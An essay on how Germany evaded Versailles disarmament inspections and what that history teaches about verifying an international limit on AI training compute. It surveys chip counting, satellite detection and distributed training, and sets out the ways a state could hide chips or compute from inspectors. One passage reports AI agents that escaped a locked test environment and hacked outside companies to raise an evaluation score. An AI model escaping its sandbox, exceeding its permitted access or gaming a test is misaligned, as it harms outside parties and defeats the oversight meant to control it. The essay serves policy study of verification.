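# Covert rearmament under the interwar treaties and what it teaches about verifying limits on AI

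## What the interwar treaties limited and what an AI limit would cover

Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles on 28 June 1919, seven months after the First World War armistice. Part V, the military clauses, limited Germany's army, navy, air force and arms industry. Over the next two decades Germany secretly evaded many of those limits. In the same period Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their own warships, and several navies have been accused of building ships heavier than the rules allowed.

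Both episodes are relevant because governments may soon need a way to catch cheating on an agreement to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No AI treaty is in force, so there are no violations to study, and older arms limits are the nearest thing to evidence.

### The military clauses

By 31 March 1920 Germany had to cut its army to 100,000 men, including no more than 4,000 officers, and could use it only to keep order at home and guard the frontier. The articles in Harvard Law School Library's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) also limited the army to seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. Tanner (1992), in a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains that without such a rule Germany could have spread its 100,000 men over many skeleton divisions and filled them up in a crisis. The treaty abolished conscription and required soldiers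 to enlist for twelve years and new officers for twenty-five. Only a twentieth of the force could leave early in any year. Germany therefore could not train new recruits each year and send them home as a reserve.

The treaty required Germany to disband the Great General Staff, the corps of officers that planned its wars, and forbade rebuilding it "in any form". It even barred universities, veterans' societies and shooting clubs from teaching their members to use arms.

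The treaty banned Germany from making or importing tanks, armoured cars and poison gas. The naval and air clauses, which HistoryCentral reproduces, banned submarines, "even for commercial purposes", and any military or naval air force. The navy could have 15,000 men and keep in service six battleships of an old type, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats. Any replacement for a battleship could displace no more than 10,000 tons. But the ban on making aircraft of any kind lasted only six months, so the treaty left room for a civil aircraft industry.

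A country forbidden to own a weapon can still build it for a foreign customer or learn to use it in another country. The drafters foresaw both, so they barred Germany from importing or exporting arms and let it make them only in factories that the Allies had approved. Germany also could not send military missions abroad, and it had to stop its citizens from leaving to train foreign forces.

The treaty still had gaps. It did not control German military spending, although Marshal Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies, had wanted it to. According to Tanner, Germany exploited this by investing heavily in military research and development. Part V also did not define "war material", so inspectors had to decide case by case whether, for example, a sporting rifle counted.

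The Allies set these terms without Germany's participation. A German delegation offered to accept disarmament provided that Germany could join the League of Nations, the other members disarmed and ended conscription within two years, and no international body supervised the process. The Allies refused to negotiate and sent in commissions of inspectors. The main one, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission (the Control Commission), could go anywhere in Germany as often as it liked and worked there until early 1927.

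### The naval treaties

Five powers signed the Washington Treaty on 6 February 1922, each accepting limits on its own arms. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of the arms agreements made between the wars, concludes that economic self-interest was at least as strong a motive as the wish for peace.

The 1922 treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and of aircraft carriers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States). The London Treaty of 1930 added caps on smaller warships for the three powers that accepted them (*International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps). Both treaties measured tonnage by standard displacement, a ship's weight ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

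| Category and treaty | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, 1922 | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, 1922 | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, 1930 | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no cap | no cap |
| Other cruisers, 1930 | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no cap | no cap |
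| Destroyers, 1930 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no cap | no cap |
| Submarines, 1930 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no cap | no cap |

The U.S. State Department's *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*, official notes on the treaty system, gives the Washington ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. However, the capital ship figures work out to 5:5:3:1.67:1.67, and the carrier figures give France and Italy a larger share.

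The treaties also limited individual ships. A capital ship could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 16 inches. All other warships except carriers were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and navies built cruisers right up to those limits.

The powers reported their shipbuilding to each other to show that they were keeping to these limits. Under the Washington Treaty, each had to report laying down a new capital ship or carrier, give the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and draught, and report again on completion. The 1930 treaty extended this duty to most smaller warships. A third treaty, which the United States, France and Britain signed in London in 1936, dropped the limits on total tonnage but required each party to disclose its building programme every year and the details of each ship at least four months before work on it began. None of the three treaties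 allowed one navy to board another's ship and measure it. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study found no sign that the negotiators had even considered an inspection body.

A worried party could ask for a conference. Under the 1930 treaty, it could also exceed its cap if a country outside the agreement was building too much. Under the Washington Treaty, it could give two years' notice and leave when the term ended in 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934. By 1938 the American, British and French naval authorities had concluded that Japan was building capital ships of more than 35,000 tons. Japan refused their request for information, and the three governments responded by raising their own limit to 45,000 tons, as the U.S. State Department recounts.

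The Versailles limits were inspected but imposed on a resentful Germany, while the naval treaties were agreed willingly and had no inspectors. Because inspection and imposition went together, comparing the two regimes cannot show whether inspection did little good or did some good that German resentment outweighed. They went together largely because France had the leverage at Versailles to demand strict inspection of the defeated countries, and had much less leverage in the naval talks. The same problem limits what can be learned from the 1968 study, which finds little relationship between how closely a treaty was supervised and how well states obeyed it, and suggests it mattered more whether states had negotiated the terms or had them imposed.

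### Training, inference and the chips behind them

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or trillions of them, all set through training rather than written by a programmer. In the first stage, pre-training, a computer shows the model a piece of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer continues the process with chosen examples and graded tasks, which turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent that can carry out work on its own.

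Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The total used to create a model is its training compute. Running the finished model to answer a question or do a job is called inference. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the training compute, but a service with many millions of users needs a great deal of hardware. Once training ends, the model's weights are a file, and anyone who obtains the file and has enough hardware can run the model. If a limit fails to stop a training run, governments may therefore be left trying to track down copies of the file.

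Specialised processors called AI chips do the arithmetic. One widely used type, Nvidia's H100, can perform about a thousand trillion operations a second. Developers wire thousands of these chips together in data centres, buildings that supply the power and cooling.

Training also needs data and algorithms, the methods by which the model learns, but unlike chips, these are files and ideas that can cross a border unseen. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that verifying an AI limit is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them, and few companies make them. Most come from Taiwan. The heavy guns and armour plate of the 1920s similarly came from a small number of plants.

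One important difference is that a battleship was a weapon wherever it sat, while the same rack of AI chips can serve a hospital's requests in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. A foreign attaché could count battleships, but inspectors enforcing an AI limit would need workload verification as well as a chip count. Workload verification is a way to check what computation a set of chips has performed without exposing the owner's secrets. Several research groups have published sets of tools for this.

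### A worked example

A capability limit is a rule that forbids training or deploying AI systems above a stated level of computation or ability. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the fullest draft agreement for such a limit in November 2025. The institute, an American organisation, regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) as a threat to human survival. The draft is useful even to readers who do not share that view, because it is unusually specific about what a party could and could not do.

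The draft's central rule is a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code and data for review and estimate the computation in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train freely below 10^22 FLOP. Dozens of models above the ceiling already existed in 2025, some of them free to download, so the draft adds a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of older models but lets people keep using them.

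DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Treaty as a precedent for setting a limit below what the parties already have, since it made them scrap dozens of capital ships.

Each party would have 120 days to move every group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to a declared site, meaning a facility that the party has reported and opened to checks. By the same deadline, it would submit a baseline declaration, a register of those chips by location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial number. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the agreement's technical body, which could demand chain-of-custody records. A broken chip would count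 as working until officials certified its destruction. Here too the draft cites the Washington Treaty, whose parties listed their capital ships by name and tonnage.

The figure of 16 has some basis, since a cheat using one small undeclared cluster would need years to train a forbidden model. At full speed, 16 H100s perform 10^22 operations in about a week. They would need roughly two years to reach 10^24, and longer in practice, because chips rarely run at full speed in training. The cap on older models is less well protected. The same 16 chips could pass 10^23 in about ten weeks, so a party could give an existing model a good deal of extra training on unmonitored hardware, though the draft forbids it.

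The drafters would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use FLOP as a stand-in. Tonnage was likewise a stand-in for fighting power, and designers found ways to get more fighting power from the same tonnage. In the late 1920s Germany began its "pocket battleships", officially within the 10,000 tons that Versailles allowed. According to the U.S. State Department, welded hulls and other weight-saving measures let the designers fit enough armour and guns to make the ships' striking power comparable to a battleship's. In AI, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls about threefold each year. If that rate has held since mid-2025, when they chose their numbers, a run of 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2026 would match a mid-2025 run four or five times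 as large.

The draft would also prohibit research on more efficient training methods. Officials would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, on the reasoning that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work. This is the most intrusive part of the plan and probably the hardest to verify, because a party cannot list what its engineers have worked out the way it can list its chips by serial number.

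The draft combines features of the interwar naval treaties and the Treaty of Versailles. The United States and China would negotiate it as equals, as the naval powers did, and each would hold a veto over the technical body. Inspection would be closer to Versailles, with outsiders on site. Countries that stayed out would be closer to Germany's position in 1919, cut off from AI chips and facing sanctions or worse if they tried to build superintelligence.

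Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They also accept that letting any chips survive shortens the breakout time, the time a party needs to go from apparent compliance to a forbidden capability. A government that expelled the inspectors would still have its data centres. Destroying the chips would lengthen the breakout time to perhaps a decade or more, but it would also end the lawful uses the draft tries to protect.

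### Where the politics stands

As of December 2026, no treaty limits the training or deployment of AI models in this way, but the idea has moved closer to mainstream politics over the past half year.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training because of the incident, and that chief executive Sam Altman later said developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

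A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research done by AI systems. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, noted that senior executives had signed. By 2 August, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the signatories want the means of coordination ready for later and do not ask anyone to slow down now, which is a narrower request than some headlines suggested.

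In November, Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation that would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block risky training, and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

Governments have agreed to less in writing. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that President Trump said after meeting President Xi in November that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Nothing made public from either meeting includes a number that an inspector could check.

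If the two governments ever do write such numbers down, a party that wanted to cheat would have most of the interwar methods open to it:

- Germany hid weapons from the inspectors at home, much as a state could leave chips off its register.
- German forces tested and trained with banned weapons at bases in the Soviet Union; a developer could use data centres abroad.
- The navy drew on secret funds and a design firm in The Hague to keep submarine work going. Chip buyers can use front companies too.
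- Officers, engineers and designs stayed together for later use, and a research team with its training code could do the same.
- Airliners and auxiliary ships went into service in forms that the military could convert, as an inference data centre can switch to training.
- Navies declared warships at less than their true weight. For an AI developer the figure to shave would be training compute.

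## Allied inspectors in Germany, 1919 to 1927

The most direct way for Germany to cheat was to hide weapons at home, and the Allies sent inspectors to prevent this. The treaty set up three commissions, for the army, the navy and the air force. The largest, for the army, was the Control Commission, which worked from Berlin under the French general Charles Nollet. It carried out more than 33,000 inspections but never established how many weapons Germany had held at the start. Many of its later disputes with the German government arose from this missing figure.

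### What the inspectors could do

Articles 204 to 213 of the treaty set out the commissions' powers. Article 205 let inspectors go anywhere, and Germany could not refuse a visit. Germany also paid for the inspectors' stay, which according to Tanner had cost more than 38 million gold marks by 1924.

Article 208 set the order of work. Germany would first report where its weapons, munitions and arms factories were and what quantities it held. Inspectors would check those reports on the spot, take delivery of everything above the treaty limits and watch the Germans destroy it. They would then choose which factories could keep making arms and see that the others closed or switched to civilian goods. After that the commissions would leave, and under Article 213 the Council of the League of Nations could order further investigations by majority vote. The treaty set 31 March 1920 as the deadline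 for disarmament, less than three months after it came into force.

The Control Commission had three sub-commissions, for troop numbers, armaments and fortifications. Nollet put his staff at 337 officers and about 700 enlisted men. General Morgan, a British officer on the troop-numbers sub-commission, thought this far too few to search a country the size of Germany.

The Allies wanted more than visits at the most important factories, so they stationed eight officers permanently in Essen, the home of the Krupp arms works. Germany objected that the right to make frequent visits did not allow inspectors to stay, but Marshal Foch, whose committee at Versailles oversaw the commissions, overruled the objection. The inspectors caught a breach in Essen, where a works was still making 77-millimetre guns in 1920. Krupp did not begin to demolish its large gun-making plants until October 1925, according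 to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study.

Article 206 required Germany to attach a representative to each commission, to receive its requests and supply documents. The German Defence Ministry expanded this role into a liaison office, the Army Peace Commission, under General August von Cramon. German officers had expected the inspectors to arrive unannounced and were surprised that the Allies tolerated the office. Because it helped arrange visits, the office knew of them in advance, and inspectors spent much of their time at places that had already been warned.

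Liaison officers also delayed inspections in other ways. Some declined to answer questions without higher authority, or postponed a visit because, they said, a crowd might attack the inspectors. Sometimes the liaison officer failed to appear, and the German in charge of the barracks or factory used his absence as a reason to keep the inspectors out. The naval commission complained in 1920 that liaison officers were "undoubtedly parties to the concealment of war material".

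Crowds sometimes endangered the inspectors. In the autumn of 1922, people stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau. But General Bingham, the British head of the armaments sub-commission, regarded these incidents as exceptions and thought the work as a whole had gone smoothly.

### What they found

Tanner reports 33,381 inspections in 39 and a half months of active work, or about 28 a day. The commission was active for less than half the time between the first trial visits in September 1919 and the departure of the last inspectors at the end of January 1927.

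Under Allied supervision, Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 13,383 aircraft by the spring of 1922. Inspectors also found 600 hidden barrels for 105-millimetre guns at a plant in Saxony, about seven times the number of howitzers of that calibre that the treaty allowed the German army. The air commission found that four factories had built or were building 57 civilian aircraft without permission.

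The biggest single effort was the general inspection of 1924–25, which the Allies held to decide whether Germany had finished disarming. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study gives almost 800 visits for the first six weeks, starting on 8 September 1924, and Tanner gives more than 2,000 for all five months, to 25 January 1925. At the opening pace the total would have been about 2,600, so the two counts are consistent if the work slowed a little over the winter.

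The general inspection found that Germany had complied in 95 per cent of cases, but that figure gave trivial and serious defaults equal weight. The Allies' preliminary report of January 1925 listed six continuing breaches. Germany had revived the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. It had left numerous factories unconverted and had not surrendered all its surplus war material. Its police still had a military character, and it had not passed some of the laws the Allies had demanded. The first two breaches undermined the treaty's central purpose, which was to stop Germany from planning a large war and building up a trained reserve.

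Historians who later read captured German documents judged the commissions favorably. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study concludes that no important evasion escaped them, although many details did. It cautions that people who break treaties may not record what they did. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with another passage in the study, which names four fields in which the commissions failed to uncover secret activity at the time, including military cooperation with the Soviet Union. It seems that the inspectors were good at finding forbidden things and people inside Germany, and usually knew roughly what was going on, but could rarely prove its scale.

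### Why so much escaped the count

The commissions arrived late. Germany signed the treaty in June 1919, but it did not come into force until January 1920, largely because nobody knew whether the United States would ratify it. In the meantime the German army demobilised, hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into private hands, and officials destroyed or gave away others with no Allied officer present. When the inspectors asked about missing weapons, the Germans could say they had already destroyed them.

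A baseline declaration and an early inspection to check it would have settled many of these arguments. The Allies asked for lists of what Germany had held at the armistice. They were still asking in September 1922, nearly four years after the fighting ended, and documents on weapons stocks were again among the items outstanding in June 1925. According to Tanner, the Allies never obtained accurate figures for German holdings.

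Anthony Fokker, a Dutch aircraft maker who had supplied the German air force during the war, exploited the confusion. His best-known fighter, the D.VII, worried the Allies so much that they named it in the armistice terms. After the armistice, he and his staff hid aircraft in barns and other buildings around the German countryside. They then loaded the aircraft onto trains, disguised their shape with tarpaulins and rigging, and staged diversions as the trains crossed into Holland. Fokker got out about 120 D.VIIs and 400 engines, part of a haul worth an estimated $8 million. He left a few airframes for the inspectors to find so that nobody would suspect the rest had gone.

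Fokker probably acted mainly to save his business. The military loss was small, since 120 fighters amounted to less than one per cent of the aircraft that Germany destroyed. But if the inspectors had had a list of airframes by serial number, the decoys would not have worked. A search of freight trains at the Dutch border might also have caught him.

The inspectors also had to decide what counted as "war material", which the treaty left undefined, and the Germans could dispute every ruling. Morgan asked whether the term included a field kitchen, a motor lorry, or an ingot of gun steel not yet bored and rifled. Factories were even harder to classify. Nitrogen compounds go into both fertiliser and gunpowder, and Bingham remarked that the machines for making sporting rifles and military rifles were practically the same.

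Another weakness was that the treaty left destroying the weapons to the German government, and the inspectors only supervised. (In Iraq after 1991, by contrast, United Nations inspectors carried out the disarmament measures themselves.) The naval commission complained that a German disposal agency had repeatedly removed arms and got rid of them without asking it first. Each time, the inspectors lost the chance to check an item off. In August 1921 the Allies had still not finished an inventory of the surrendered weapons, which lay in hundreds of depots around the country.

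The commissions' mandate covered only the clauses that gave Germany a deadline, roughly half of the military terms. The permanent bans on importing arms and on making tanks or poison gas had no deadline, so it was unclear who should check them.

Disagreement among the Allies then slowed the Control Commission's work. The commission had at first decided by majority vote. French officers had taken the places reserved for Americans after the United States stayed out, which gave France four of the nine votes and, with Belgium's one, a majority. Britain came to see the commission as an instrument of French policy. In 1923 the Allied ambassadors in Paris, who supervised the commission, required its decisions to be unanimous, so any member could block an inspection.

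Inspections almost stopped in January 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, because Germany had fallen behind on reparations. Germany refused to cooperate with any inspection that included French or Belgian officers, and Britain agreed not to carry out inspections without them. Only three visits took place that year. Regular inspections did not resume until the general inspection of September 1924, so Germany had some twenty months with almost no inspections.

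Finally, the right to go anywhere ended at the German border, and some of the most serious violations took place in the Soviet Union.

### Counting chips at declared sites

Inspecting AI data centres would in some ways be easier than inspecting interwar Germany. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks: confirming that each party uses its declared chips as it claims, and making sure that nobody is using undeclared ones. The Control Commission faced the same two tasks with factories and arms dumps.

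*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-technology method for declared sites that governments could start using immediately. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to ensure that the chips stay there. The cameras do part of the work of the eight officers in Essen at far lower cost. They also remove most of the benefit a site would get from advance warning of an inspection, because they are already running when the warning comes.

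Chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the response times would show roughly how far away it was. This would spare companies a visit, but each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think that most existing technical proposals of this kind need years of development, and that physical access can often replace them in the meantime.

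Inspectors verifying limits on AI would also need a way to stop a violation at a site they could not fully check. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that once a party has gathered its chips into monitored buildings, an operator can cut power to a whole building from a single point. They would have inspectors switch off any hardware whose use they could not verify and check that it stayed off. The Control Commission had no comparable power, and when it was obstructed it had to ask the Allied governments for diplomatic pressure or sanctions.

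Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts (MW), enough to run about 10,000 H100 chips. At the general inspection's pace of about 100 visits a week, a force like the Control Commission could have visited all of them in about three months. The same estimate puts 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, and visiting those would take the same inspectors two to six years. Many of those buildings contain no AI chips, but an inspector would have to look inside to be sure.

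The problem of definition would also recur with AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only specialised AI chips, leaving out consumer graphics cards, which people buy for video games but can also use to train models. They leave open whether enough of those cards together could break a limit. Unless an agreement specified which chips it covered, its inspectors would argue over graphics cards as Bingham's officers argued over sporting rifles.

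### Finding undeclared sites from outside

The Control Commission found hidden weapons by searching buildings and, in many cases, by paying informers. Modern inspectors could also watch from a distance, though how well this works depends mostly on the size of the hidden site.

Satellites are the most useful remote tool, because a government can use them without anyone's permission. They find data centres largely by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s, or other chips of equal power, gives off about 10 MW of heat through cooling towers or large chillers. It stands out because it may cover only about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of the rest do. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips is of a kind also used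 on hotels, hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW and that detection falls off sharply below that. The figure comes from one researcher's image classifier, which caught every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is weak evidence for a precise boundary. Intelligence agencies may well do better than one researcher with public images, but they would also find small sites harder to detect, because such sites look like everything else.

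Whether 10 MW is good enough depends on the limit on training compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposed agreements, which range from 10^24 FLOP, in the draft by Scher and colleagues, to 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would take to reach those two limits if every chip ran at 40 per cent of full speed, a common rate in large training runs.

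| Chips (H100 or equal) | Power draw | Appearance from above | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Small commercial building with chillers | 4 weeks | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on an oddly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | About 150 MW | Very large site, hard to conceal | 7 hours | 10 months |

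With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a site small enough to avoid satellite detection would need eight years or more to exceed the limit, so enforcement could rely mostly on remote detection. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, computers in a container behind a warehouse could exceed it in less than a year. Satellites therefore become less useful for enforcement as limits get stricter, and governments will probably have to tighten their limits as training methods improve.

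Electricity records have a similar weakness. Unlike most commercial buildings, a data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 MW. A load of 0.1 MW would not stand out among millions of ordinary business customers. The records also come from utilities, and a government hiding a data centre could probably pressure its own power company to alter them.

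Heat can give a site away, but a cheating state can disperse it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. The cluster would release 150 to 200 MW of heat, yet Teague and colleagues judge that thermal cameras would probably miss it except in shallow, calm water. Upkeep makes the scheme unattractive. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and many faults in such clusters need a technician to unplug and clean a part by hand. Laying the power cable would also occupy one of perhaps 20 to 30 suitable ships, most of which outsiders can track. Teague and colleagues think that a state would more likely go underground or disguise the site as a factory. A hidden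 site on land would need the same technicians, any of whom could reveal it.

Supplier records avoid some of these difficulties because they start from the chips rather than the building. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. But it had matched only about 15 per cent of the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for the largest ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest and would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. They add that nobody can rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

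That is why Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips from the factory and less into searching for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The interwar record supports this approach, because even inspectors who could enter any building in Germany could not be sure they had found everything, and satellites have less access than they did.

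### Training across many small sites

A cheat can spread its chips across different sites. In ordinary training, however, thousands of chips share their adjustments to the model after every step, over very fast cables. A home internet connection would be far too slow for this. At 100 megabits a second, one full exchange for a model with 405 billion parameters would take about 18 hours.

Newer methods get round this by sharing less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own portion of the text, and the sites occasionally merge their changes and continue from the combined version. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained over the internet, merging only once every 38 minutes. Such methods would help a developer who rented chips from several cloud companies and kept each rental below the size that the company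 must report. The paper calls splitting rentals this way "compute structuring", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to money launderers splitting transactions to stay under a bank's reporting limit. Cloud companies could look for the pattern in the volume and destinations of their customers' traffic, but only if they shared what they saw, and the developer could make the pattern harder to detect by merging even less often.

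A state could also use its own small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) examines whether a well-funded developer could train a model like Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered, linked only by home-grade internet. The original model took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40 per cent of full speed, and with no time lost to communication, matching it would take about 200 such clusters running for a year. With 3,200 chips at 200 addresses, that would be a large operation to hide. But ten clusters could reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in six months, using about $5 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. Real runs would be slower, since merging the clusters' results takes time and merging them infrequently makes training less efficient, but even a run several times slower would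 be within reach of any government and many companies.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests several responses. The mildest is to cap the memory of unregistered clusters. Training a 405-billion-parameter model takes several times more memory than 16 H100s have, so several clusters must already work together to hold one copy. With a cap, each copy would need more clusters, and they would have to exchange more data. If that failed, governments could lower the size at which clusters must register, which would bring inspectors into many more offices and laboratories. They could also hand the problem to their intelligence agencies or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although a skilled cheat might disguise it.

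*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that AI computation is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling all networked computers, which he considers unrealistic at best. The paper also warns that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. That would defeat a regime that relied on spotting buildings but do less damage to one that tracked chips, because a cheat who spread 3,200 chips over 200 sites would still have to obtain all 3,200.

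Developers can have innocent reasons to split a training run, too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, because no single place could easily supply that much electricity. Each site would be visible from space, but an inspector at one of them would see only a twelfth of the computation. Inspectors would have to add up their findings from all the sites to tell whether the run broke a limit.

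### Beginning without a count

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if an agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, hidden stock is a problem only at the start, because no new chips can be added to it. But chips that a party leaves out of its baseline declaration stay outside the system until someone finds them or they wear out.

A regime that skipped the count would repeat several failures of the 1920s. Its inspectors could not disprove a claim that missing chips had broken down or gone abroad before the agreement began, just as the Allies could not check what Germany said it had destroyed in 1919. They would also struggle to interpret what they found. When the Allied inspectors found 600 gun barrels in Saxony, they could not tell whether that was most of the hidden stock or a small part of it. The AI inspectors also could not say when the first stage of their work was complete, a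 question the Allies and Germany argued about from 1921 until the Allied inspectors left.

The general inspection found Germany compliant in 95 per cent of cases. A register that covered the same share of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data would still miss about a million, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

Fokker's trains show the danger of a slow start. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for registration, and ratification could add months before that. AI chips are much easier to move than fighter aircraft. A server that holds eight H100s fits on a pallet, and 120 days is plenty of time to send a few thousand of them over a border. The best protection would be to build a list of chips from the sales records of the few companies that make them, before the deadline and preferably before negotiations begin. The Allies depended on Germany to report its own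 stocks, but a modern inspectorate could arrive with an independent figure and ask the party to explain any difference from its declaration.

Counting chips would not fix the Control Commission's other faults. The American and Chinese vetoes in the draft would recreate the unanimity rule of 1923 from the start. Suspending inspections, as happened during the Ruhr crisis, would matter far more today. Germany could hide or make some guns in twenty months without inspectors, but a declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft's ceiling in three days. A count of the chips inside a country would also miss those that its companies rent or own elsewhere.

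## German bases in the Soviet Union

From 1925 to 1933 the German army trained fighter pilots, tested tanks and sprayed poison gas from aircraft at bases in the Soviet Union. The military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles forbade all three, but the Control Commission had no right to go there. The Soviet Union had not signed the treaty, so it broke no promise to the Allies by hosting the bases. A country that stayed outside an AI agreement could similarly let a signatory use its data centres for prohibited work.

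### The secret agreements

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, wanted a partner against Poland, which held land that had belonged to Germany and to the Russian Empire. In 1919 he sent Enver Pasha, a former Turkish minister in hiding for his part in the mass killing of Armenians, to Moscow as an unofficial envoy. Enver's plane crashed in Lithuania, where the authorities detained him with sensitive German military papers. A junior German officer broke him out before the Allies could get the papers, according to War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*. Enver tried again in 1920 and reached Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army.

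In 1921 the German army set up a secret liaison office, Special Group Russia, to find German firms willing to work in the Soviet Union. The two countries publicly restored diplomatic relations in April 1922 with the Treaty of Rapallo. That summer their officers met in secret and agreed on a framework for military cooperation. The German government oversaw the army only sporadically in these talks (Ian Johnson, *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*), so some ministers who denied the cooperation may have believed what they said.

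### The factories

Seeckt first wanted German firms to make aircraft, shells and gas in the Soviet Union, out of the inspectors' reach, so that they could supply the German army in a future war with France. The firms were to work through concessions, contracts under which a foreign company leased and ran a Soviet plant and shared the profits with the state. Over twelve years the Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 concessions and technical aid agreements with German firms. From March 1922 the German army also put its own money into some of them, including a large Junkers aircraft works at Fili, outside Moscow, and a group of chemical weapons plants near Samara.

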